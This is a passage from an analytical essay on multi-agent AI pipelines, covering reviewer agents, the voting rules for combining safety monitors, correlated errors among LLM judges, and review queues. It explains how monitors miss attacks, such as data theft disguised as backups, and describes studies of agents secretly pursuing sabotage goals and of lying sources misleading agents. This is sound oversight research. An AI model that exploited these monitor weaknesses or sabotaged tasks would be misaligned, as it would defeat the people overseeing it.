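A worker that ignores false alarms may also ignore useful criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. It compared two ways of organising agents that all ran gpt-oss-120b. One was a pipeline in which a planner broke down the problem, an executor answered it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. In the other, three equal agents discussed a shared answer and submitted it only if all three approved.

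| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| False alarms after which the correct answer stayed | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but two-thirds of its useful objections had no immediate effect on the answer. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. The agents in the discussion acted on nearly all useful objections. They also gave in to more false alarms, but their final accuracy was still higher.

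In the formula, a worker's willingness to revise affects both c and d. If the worker acts on twice as many objections of both kinds, and its revisions succeed and fail at the same rates as before, both terms double, and so does the reviewer's net effect, whether that is a gain or a loss. Telling workers to take criticism seriously is therefore good advice only after someone has measured how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

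Getting an executor to act on useful objections can also be hard. When Yang and colleagues required the executor to acknowledge each objection, the share of useful objections that changed the answer dropped from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could apparently satisfy the requirement by acknowledging objections without acting on them. When they placed the reviewer's guidance in the executor's working text, accuracy rose to 86.3%, although only 22.7% of useful objections changed the answer, a smaller share than in the original pipeline. The use of criticism therefore cannot fully explain accuracy. The pipeline and the discussion also differed in who saw the answer, who spoke and who had to approve, so comparing them does not isolate one cause. A smaller run with Google's Gemma 3 models produced an even wider gap in the use of criticism (9.2% against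 74.2%), but the ranking of the designs changed.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

In 2023, before these experiments, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback did not improve and often got worse. Those models are long out of date, but the finding led other researchers to ask what goes wrong when a model revises.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined every case in which a model changed an answer after reviewing its own work or seeing other agents' answers in a debate. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. With self-review, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

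Most of the wrong changes behind the 53% to 94% range may be harmless, because accuracy stays the same if an answer is wrong both before and after the change. In Tanveer's experiment, the worker changed 24 answers after objections from gpt-oss-20b. Half ended up wrong, but none of those had been right before, and accuracy rose by 12 points. Nilayam and colleagues have a similar case in their data. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They attribute much of that gain to majority voting among the copies.

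They also predict more generally that extra agents or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The change in accuracy depends on how many answers go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong. Failed repairs that replace one wrong answer with another affect neither number, however many there are.

Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of all changes replaced a correct answer, which does not fit their result for GPT-4.1 on the science questions. The model changed about 22 of every 100 answers, and about a third of the new answers were right, so it corrected roughly 7. If it had replaced almost no correct answers, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. Accuracy fell by 2 points instead, so about 9 of every 100 answers must have gone from right to wrong or become unreadable. The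 loss of accuracy is plausible and agrees with the 2023 finding, but the claim that correct answers were almost never affected looks mistaken.

Their smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, shows that the break-even point does not guarantee that review will help. It got about 42% of a set of school mathematics problems right at first, which left many errors to repair, but self-review lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Reviewing a weak worker helps only if the objections lead to repairs, and this model rarely found the right answer on its second try.

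### Is another model family better?

Tanveer's results seem to favour a reviewer from another model family over self-review. The worker's own model objected to 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b did not object to, and the reverse never happened. But Tanveer tested only one model for each kind of review, so the advantage could come from gpt-oss-20b's ability rather than its family. Tanveer does not report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b can solve by itself.

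The coding experiment shows that a reviewer from a different model family doesn't always help. Claude and Codex come from different companies, yet the pair gained 18.1 points with one as the reviewer and lost 8.6 when they swapped roles. Codex reviewing its own work did much better than Codex reviewing Claude's.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, introduced in the opening section for its results on company finances, gives further evidence that order matters. In its main verification experiment, a planner wrote a plan for a task involving many software tools, a verifier could ask for up to two revisions, and a third agent, always MiniMax-M2.7, carried out the plan.

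| Planner | Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | none | 69.9% | not given |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | $0.050 |

GPT-5.4, the better planner, raised GLM-5.1's result by 13.9 points when it served as verifier, while GLM-5.1 lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.1 points in the same role. The best team was also cheap, because checking a short plan takes less work than writing one. According to *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, a verifier is worth its cost only if it plans better than the model it checks. This rule is too strict, because GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points from checking its own plans and Codex gained 12.9 from reviewing its own code. The two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, gained nothing from self-review.

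A common suggestion for reducing damage is to tell the reviewer to leave the work alone when in doubt. Xiang and colleagues propose this as a next step for their own prompts, which did not have the reviewer decide separately whether to intervene. In the planning experiment, the verifier was already instructed to approve every plan unless it found a concrete defect, and the weaker verifier still did harm.

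Outside coding and mathematics, extra agents can fail to help for a simpler reason, which is that a single agent may leave little for them to repair. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2026), in *The Future is Agentic*, compared a single model call with several multi-agent pipelines at predicting which product an Amazon shopper would choose next. For a representative sample of shoppers, the single call was Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative they tested improved one measure, such as ranking quality, without doing worse on another, such as cost. The additional agents helped mainly with shoppers whose past purchases were very varied. The study combined several kinds of agents, so it provides little evidence about reviewers in particular. However, its advice to send only the difficult cases to the larger pipeline agrees with the formula, because a single agent leaves the most to repair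 in those cases.

### When the objection comes with evidence

Supporters of more checking can reply that most of these reviewers relied only on their own reading. Xiang and colleagues say this about their own experiment and expect a reviewer that could run the code to do better.

Tests can reduce the damage term in two ways. A correct program passes a sound test, so false alarms become rare. The pipeline can also rerun the tests after a revision and keep the original if the new version fails a test the original passed. Revisions then cannot damage anything the tests cover, so only the repair term remains there, and it cannot be negative.

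If the pipeline in the coding experiment had been able to use the hidden tests to choose between each draft and its reviewed version, it would have kept the 3 repairs Codex made when reviewing Claude's programs and undone the 13 breakages. Then 109 of the 116 programs (94.0%) would have passed, a gain of 2.6 points from review instead of a loss of 8.6. This is an upper limit, because the hidden tests also defined which programs counted as correct, and no real project has tests that complete.

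Yang and colleagues provide the closest to a direct result. They let a single agent submit an answer, receive a verdict from an outside evaluator that had reference answers, and try again if it failed. Accuracy rose from 57.4% on the first submission to 78.8% at the end. On its second attempt, the agent solved 37% of the problems it had first failed. It stopped as soon as the evaluator accepted an answer, so it could not go on to break a correct one. It used 48,123 tokens per problem, compared with 18,385 for a model that answered once and 400,351 for the pipeline with a reviewer. But a shop building a new checkout page has no reference answers. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of extra attempts.

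The same experiment gives some support to review without outside evidence. Before any verdict arrived, the pipeline had 72.8% of its answers right and the open discussion 78.6%, compared with 57.4% for the single agent using the same model. Part of the pipeline's gain may come from its planner. Working together added almost nothing to final accuracy on the two easiest of the ten levels, but on levels six to nine the pipeline gained about 10 to 16 points and the discussion about 14 to 20. The formula predicts this pattern because a worker that fails more often leaves more errors to repair.

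None of these experiments compared the same reviewer with and without access to tests, which would be the most direct way to measure what test evidence adds. Tests also have gaps. If the shop's tests cover the discount codes but not the refund page, a reviewer's unnecessary rewrite can pass every test and still break refunds.

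## How several monitors combine their verdicts

Few projects have tests complete enough to settle every objection, but a team can also ask several checkers and compare their verdicts. The pipeline then needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one decision, and a bad rule makes premise 1 false. In the constructed example below, people find 86 harmful actions when the pipeline has one monitor and only 21 when it has five. With a different rule, the same five monitors lead people to find nearly 100.

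### Five monitors and 2,000 inspections

Suppose n monitors watch the same actions, each with recall r and false-alarm rate f. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one monitor makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Three simple rules are:

- **Any monitor can raise the alarm.** A harmful action escapes only if all n monitors miss it, so recall rises to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate also rises, to 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.
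- **All monitors must object.** Recall falls to rⁿ and the false-alarm rate to fⁿ.
- **A majority must object.** This is one case of requiring at least k of the n monitors. Recall is then the sum of C(n, j)·rʲ·(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j monitors out of n. Putting f in place of r gives the false-alarm rate.

In one month, the online shop's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Each monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. The rule for combining their verdicts determines which actions become alerts. People can examine 2,000 alerts that month, and if there are more, they choose which to examine at random.

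| Rule | Harmful actions among the alerts | Harmless actions among the alerts | Total alerts | Harmful actions that people find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 | 86 |
| Any of five | 100 | 9,598 | 9,698 | 21 |
| At least two of five | 100 | 384 | 484 | 100 |
| Majority (three of five) | 99 | 8 | 107 | 99 |
| All five | 59 | 0 | 59 | 59 |

When any one of the five monitors can raise an alert, nearly every harmful action is flagged, but so are thousands of harmless ones. Only about 1 alert in 97 is for a harmful action, compared with 1 in 23 for a single monitor, and people have time to check only a fifth of the alerts. They would have to check about 8,700 to find 90 harmful actions, the number that a single monitor flags.

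Requiring a second alarm removes about 9,200 alerts, almost none of them for harmful actions. With 90% recall, a harmful action very rarely sets off exactly one monitor out of five, so only about 1 in 200,000 of the single-alarm alerts is real. By comparison, 1 in 1,000 of all actions is harmful. An action that sets off only one monitor is therefore less likely to be harmful than one picked at random, because four silent monitors are stronger evidence of safety than one alarm is of harm.

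Supporters of more monitoring can fairly reply that people needn't choose at random. If they started with the alerts that two or more monitors had raised, they would find nearly all the harmful actions in the first 484 and still have time for about 1,500 others. The extra verdicts do no damage to a team that sorts its alerts well. (*Review queues, delays and skipped checks* deals with the alerts that have to wait.)

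If an alarm blocks the action without asking anyone, false alarms interrupt the workers instead. If errors on different actions are also independent, one monitor interrupts a task of 50 harmless actions at least once in 64% of cases. With five monitors, the figure is 99% if any one of them can block an action and 18% if two must agree.

Real monitors are seldom equally good. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compared combination rules on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. One monitor, the language model Gemma 4, caught 419 attacks by itself and raised 57 false alarms. Letting fixed rules raise the alarm as well added 27 false alarms. Requiring both to agree removed most of the false alarms but missed most of the attacks, because the fixed rules missed every attack of medium or high difficulty. A majority vote of the rules, a behavioural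 check and the model had the same weakness. A better arrangement let only the most precise rules act on their own and left every other message to the model. Its results matched the model's own exactly, and 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed a model call.

### What a majority vote can and cannot do

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number of independent voters, each right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 68% with five and 98% with 101.

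If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, among five 32%, and among 101 about 2%.

Even good monitors can miss most attacks of a particular kind. A monitor with 90% recall overall may detect only 40% of the thefts of customer data that an attacker disguises as backups. A majority vote of five such monitors catches 32% of those thefts, fewer than one monitor alone. Requiring two of the five to flag a theft catches 66%, and letting any one of them raise the alarm catches 92%. This last rule looked worst in the first example, but it is the best of the three at detecting disguised attacks, provided that somebody can examine the alerts. Average recall is therefore not enough to choose a rule when an adversary can pick the attacks that most monitors miss.

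Voters who are better than chance can also do harm by outvoting a better one. Suppose one monitor is right 90% of the time, and the team adds two that are right 60% of the time. The majority is right in two cases:

- The strong monitor is right and at least one weak one agrees: 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.756.
- The strong monitor is wrong and both weak ones are right: 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036.

The total is 79%, so the two additions cost 11 points.

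Weighting the votes fixes this. If both answers are equally likely at the start and errors are independent, a vote from a monitor with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p). That is 9 for the strong monitor and 1.5 for each weak one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and picks the answer with the larger total. The strong monitor's weight is 2.20 and each weak monitor's is 0.41, so two weak monitors can't overrule the strong one, and accuracy returns to the 90% it would reach alone. Six weak monitors can overrule it if they all agree, because 1.5⁶ is 11.4, which is more than 9. With six or more, accuracy rises above 90%. This is an example of the "you can always ignore it" argument, but it requires the team to know how accurate each monitor is. Where harm is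 rare or a miss is worse than a false alarm, the team also has to change the total weight needed to raise an alarm.

The same calculation shows how reliable a split vote is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right in 94% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of those where the vote is 8 to 6. If the advisers' errors are independent, only the margin matters, so two such advisers who agree are also right 84.5% of the time.

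Advisers often disagree even on excellent panels. When 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A pipeline that waits for unanimity, or treats every disagreement as a malfunction, will therefore make worse use of its monitors as it adds more.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

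Everything so far assumes independent errors. Monitors built on similar models tend to fail on the same cases, and a standard formula estimates how much this costs. Score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that a monitor is right, and ρ the average correlation between two monitors' scores (0 for independent errors, 1 for errors that always coincide). The share of n monitors that are right then has a variance of

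p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives this expression for voting agents. Independent monitors would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent monitors whose average would fluctuate as much:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the correction to work on juries by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). If ρ is 0.5, three monitors count as 1.5, five as 1.67 and nine as 1.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many monitors the team adds.

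In the alert example, suppose instead that all five monitors miss the same 5 harmful actions, and that 1% of harmless actions, such as an unusual nightly backup, set off all five. If we adjust the remaining errors so that each monitor still has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, the correlation between the monitors' errors is about 0.5. Requiring two alarms now produces about 1,190 alerts instead of 484, and people find 95 harmful actions, compared with 86 using one monitor. No rule for combining the alarms can catch the 5 that all the monitors miss. Letting any monitor raise the alarm is still worse than using one monitor, but people now find 32 harmful actions instead of 21 because the monitors' false alarms often fall on the same action.

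The effective number measures how much the average verdict fluctuates, which doesn't determine accuracy by itself. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the accuracy limit directly for one kind of shared error. Each model has a hidden score on each question and errs when that score falls below a cut-off. The correlation between scores is the same for every pair of models. If every model is right 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models leaves the majority wrong about 3.5% of the time (calculated from the formula in the proof). That is lower than a single model's 10% error rate, but the majority never reaches the certainty that Condorcet's theorem predicts.

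### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. More accurate monitors may therefore be more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

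Shared errors also affect judging. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In a pipeline, therefore, it matters how closely a monitor's errors correlate with the worker's, as well as with those of other monitors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On two other sets of language questions and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the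 panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main set, the panel of nine judges became more accurate when any one of six of them was removed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy improved the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points on the main set. The judges' error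 rates on that set ranged from 28% to 36%, so there was little reason to give any judge much more weight than another, and accuracy weights can't correct a mistake that most judges share.

Some of these results may overstate the problem for monitors. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, the effective number was still only 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Also, the best judge can be identified only after the correct answers are known. Kohli reports a larger effective number for people, between 4.0 and 5.8 for ten sampled annotators, but the human majority defined the correct answers, so people could not all be wrong together.

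Other panels show similar correlations and mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the right answer. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations for product data had an effective number of only 2.6, yet the panel beat every individual judge. A low effective number thus doesn't rule out a gain, which depends largely on how much better the best member is than the rest.

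Copies of one model share the most errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from the same model. At the lowest correlation, any number of samples is equivalent to at most 1.9 independent ones, and at the highest, to just over 1. Giving copies different inputs can help a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) ran one model in three ways to identify members of the public speaking at council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 94.3% of the time (calculated from the three accuracies).

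### Different models, and weights for shared errors

Making the agents more diverse seems to help. Yang, Qu and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks with three small open models in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper listed at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. They varied the number of agents from 2 to 16 and gave them the same or different models and personas (instructions such as "you are a careful logician"). Sixteen identical agents reached 65.3% accuracy by voting. Two agents with different models and personas reached 67.7%, and the best mixed group reached 76.9%. Adding identical agents helped little beyond about four, while mixed groups kept improving up to about eight.

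The figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, so the comparison shows that a mixed group beats a typical model, but not necessarily the best one. Kohli's panel did worse than its best member despite drawing on seven families. The two results are compatible. Mixing models helps a team that can't tell which one is best, but a team that has measured its models on its own task may do better with one of them. The models in the ICLR paper had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

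Choosing judges from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Measuring how much their errors overlap is more reliable. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for shared failures beyond what question difficulty explains, giving more weight to failures on easy questions. They then weighted each verifier by its competence and reduced the weight if its errors overlapped with those of other verifiers or the model it was checking. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. The weights depend on a set of questions with known answers, which a team would have to build from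 its own past incidents.

### Evidence that only one agent holds

Voting suits monitors that have all seen the same evidence. In a pipeline, one monitor may read the workers' commands, another the network traffic and a third the database logs, and a theft may be visible in only one of these. If most monitors raise no alarm, that is then only weak evidence that no theft occurred, because those monitors could not have seen it.

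Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of whether discussion solves this. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents were decisive for the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

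The agents in each group had all the information they needed between them, so this is a failure of premise 1. Agents either did not mention what they alone knew or did not insist on it once the others seemed to agree. Adding voters who know only the common facts would make the group's verdict less accurate, as in the reverse of the jury theorem. Where one monitor can read all the logs, giving it all of them may work better than dividing them among four monitors that vote.

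Deferring to whoever dissents would be dangerous too. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes from the reports of four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making agents more trusting in general would help with the hidden facts, but it would also make agents easier for a lying source to mislead. A dissenting monitor should therefore have to show its evidence, such as a relevant log entry, so that others can check it without trusting the monitor.

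### The case for more monitors

The best evidence for groups of monitors comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They showed 50 records of an agent at work to three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 25 records, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Each model rated its suspicion from 0 to 10, then discussed the record with the other two in short messages for up to ten rounds, until they agreed on a score.

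On 19 of the 25 sabotage records, the agreed scores were closer to the truth than the average of the models' separate scores. The discussions also caused no visible increase in false alarms. The highest average score for any harmless record was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after it. All three monitors read the full record, so none of them had a decisive fact that the others lacked. This may explain why discussion worked here and failed in Anthropic's test.

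The study measured how close the suspicion scores came to the truth, but a higher score catches another attack only if it crosses the alarm threshold. The study compared discussion with averaging, but not with a rule that lets the most suspicious monitor decide. In two of its other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers, groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. The best single model beat the mixed group in three of the four tasks, though its lead in monitoring was not significant. But the best model varied by task. Google's model was the most accurate at estimating disks and the least accurate at monitoring, so a team that chose its monitor by reputation could easily have picked the wrong one.

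Discussion also makes the monitors' verdicts less independent. After the sabotage discussions, 417 of 447 private ratings repeated the agreed score. A pipeline that counted the three monitors' ratings as separate votes would be counting one verdict three times. It can avoid this by recording each monitor's verdict before the discussion starts.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends imperfect checkers on more general grounds. Safety engineers rely on several imperfect layers with different weaknesses, because an accident then happens only if every layer fails at once. If a person notices 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI system independently notices 70%, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. For a tired person who notices half the hazards, the AI system would help even more, cutting misses from 50% to 15%. These are projections, but Radpour also cites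 a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The argument is plausible for a person paired with an AI system, since a language model doesn't get tired.

The benefit shrinks as the person and the AI system miss more of the same hazards. If their misses in the first case had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 15% of the hazards instead of 6%. The benefit would shrink further if the person looked less carefully because the AI system was also looking. Radpour recognises both dangers and considers errors shared by people and machines the most serious case.

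Radpour also treats a false alarm as "operational friction" and a miss as a catastrophe. This is reasonable when people can examine every alert. In the shop, they could examine only 2,000 of 9,698 alerts, and the false alarms from the extra monitors left 79 harmful actions unexamined.

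## Review queues, delays and skipped checks

In the shop with five monitors, alerts went unexamined. A busy reviewer can delay all the work it reviews well before that happens. Premise 2 is then false, because the reviewer slows the rest of the pipeline. Delay can also make the pipeline less safe, because people and programs under time pressure start to skip checks.

### Why a reviewer with spare time still has a queue

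Suppose a reviewer can handle μ items an hour on average and λ items an hour arrive, with λ smaller than μ. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (μ − λ) hours

A reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour spends 6 minutes on each. If 8 items arrive an hour, each takes 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, of which 24 are waiting. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, each takes 2 hours. At 10 or more, waits keep getting longer.

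With 8 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle 20% of the time, yet items still wait because they arrive unevenly and some reviews run long. The reviewer can't use idle time to review items that haven't arrived yet. As the arrival rate nears the reviewer's limit, there is less idle time to clear the backlog from one rush before the next begins.

Extra workers can therefore slow every task. Suppose the online shop has 16 workers who each take two hours to write a patch, so they send this reviewer 8 patches an hour. A patch takes two and a half hours from start to verdict. With three more workers, the reviewer receives 9.5 patches an hour. The shop finishes 19% more patches per hour, but each one takes four hours.

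The formula assumes that items arrive randomly and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer, constant rates and that no items leave the queue early. Real pipelines often break these assumptions. If agents submit work in batches, waits get longer. If every review takes exactly 6 minutes, the average wait at 8 arrivals an hour halves to 12 minutes. If each worker waits for a verdict before starting its next patch, the queue can't grow without limit, but the workers sit idle while they wait.

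*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a more general model, in which AI writes drafts at almost no human cost, people check them, and missed errors return as rework. If S is the human time a task needs, the average wait before someone starts on it is

λ·E[S²] / (2·(1 − λ·E[S]))

Because of the squared term, a few very long tasks can affect the average wait more than many short ones. Suppose 0.8 tasks arrive per hour on average and a person does each by hand in one hour. The average wait is 2 hours. With AI drafts, nine tasks in ten need half an hour of checking, but the tenth takes four and a half hours because the person has to repair a mistake. The average human time per task falls from 60 to 54 minutes, yet the average wait rises to 3.2 hours.

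An AI reviewer can also add to a human reviewer's work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. If this adds one minute to each 6-minute review, the average time, including waiting, rises from 30 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes at 8 arrivals an hour. If the AI comments save a minute instead, it falls to 15 minutes. The survey doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of high volume, but its correlations can't settle the question because high volume may lead teams to adopt AI review.

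### Work that comes back

Delays grow if the reviewer sees some items more than once. If it sends back 15% of what it sees and the revised versions rejoin the queue, 8 new items an hour become 8/(1 − 0.15) = 9.4 reviews an hour. Each visit then takes 1.7 hours on average, including the wait, and an item makes 1.18 visits on average. An item therefore spends an average of 2 hours in review instead of 30 minutes, not counting the time to revise it. If the reviewer sends back 20%, it faces 10 reviews an hour and can no longer keep up.

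False alarms can push a reviewer past this limit and stall the pipeline, even if workers never damage correct work in response. The good reviewer in the earlier examples objects to 22 of every 100 patches, including 8 correct ones. If it objected to resubmitted patches at the same rate, it would have to do 10.3 reviews an hour, more than it can handle. Without the false alarms, it would have to do 9.3, and a patch would spend about 1 hour 40 minutes in review.

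*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more review rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. For the reviewer who gets 8 new items an hour, that increase would roughly double the time an item spends in review. A pipeline can limit the rounds, and Tanveer's allowed one revision with no second review, but then nobody checks whether the revision introduced a fault.

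### Waiting for the slowest check

When several checkers work in series, their delays add up, so three 10-minute checks add 30 minutes. When they work in parallel, the total delay is the time the slowest check takes. If the three times are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of 10 minutes, the slowest takes about 18 minutes on average.

Each additional parallel check makes a late verdict more likely. If each of ten checks is slow 1% of the time, at least one is slow for 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of tasks. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes the same effect in web services that send one request to many servers. If each server is slow 1% of the time, 63% of requests sent to 100 servers are slow. In a real Google service, 99% of requests got an answer from a single server within 10 milliseconds, but the time for 99% of requests to get answers from all the servers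 was 140 milliseconds. That fell to 70 milliseconds if the service stopped waiting once 95% of the answers had arrived.

When a server is slow to answer, Dean and Barroso suggest sending the same request to a second server and using whichever answer comes first. In one benchmark, this cut the time within which 99.9% of requests finished from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds, with only 2% more requests. A pipeline could rerun a late check in the same way, as long as the cause of the delay doesn't affect both copies. Dean and Barroso also describe returning results without the parts that are late. A search engine loses little by skipping a spelling correction, but a pipeline that skips a late safety check lets unchecked work through.

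### Checks that fail open or closed

Every pipeline needs a rule for what happens when a check returns no verdict. The check fails open if the work continues anyway, and fails closed if the work stops.

In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, the pipeline counted every empty review as an acceptance. During an initial run, the provider of one reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, allowed only 8,000 tokens a minute, which left the reviews of 29% of the problems empty. Their verdicts looked like ordinary approvals, but Tanveer noticed the problem because the experiment also counted unreadable reviews. Tanveer then shortened the text given to all the reviewers and redid every review. The published results come only from the new run, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

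Whether failing open or closed is better depends on the stakes. Suppose the shop has 100 patches, 80 correct and 20 faulty, and 29% of the good reviewer's verdicts go missing at random. Merging a correct patch earns 1 point, as before. Failing closed here means discarding unchecked patches.

| | Score if a faulty patch loses 2 points | Score if a faulty patch loses 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, merge everything | 40 | −120 |
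| Every review finishes | 60 | 12 |
| 29% missing, fail open | 54 | −26 |
| 29% missing, fail closed | 43 | 9 |

Failing open scores higher when merging a faulty patch loses less than 4 points, because merging an unchecked patch then still gains points on average. Above 4 points, failing closed scores higher. However, missing verdicts may not be random, since a token limit is more likely to cut off reviews of long patches, which also have more room for faults. If the pipeline holds unchecked patches instead of discarding them, they go back into the reviewer's queue.

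*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human decision with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, asking a person is too slow for effective oversight. When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the framework's options are to add people, send them fewer cases, forbid that type of action, or refuse by default.

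### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changes when AI greatly increases the amount of code. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

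| | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
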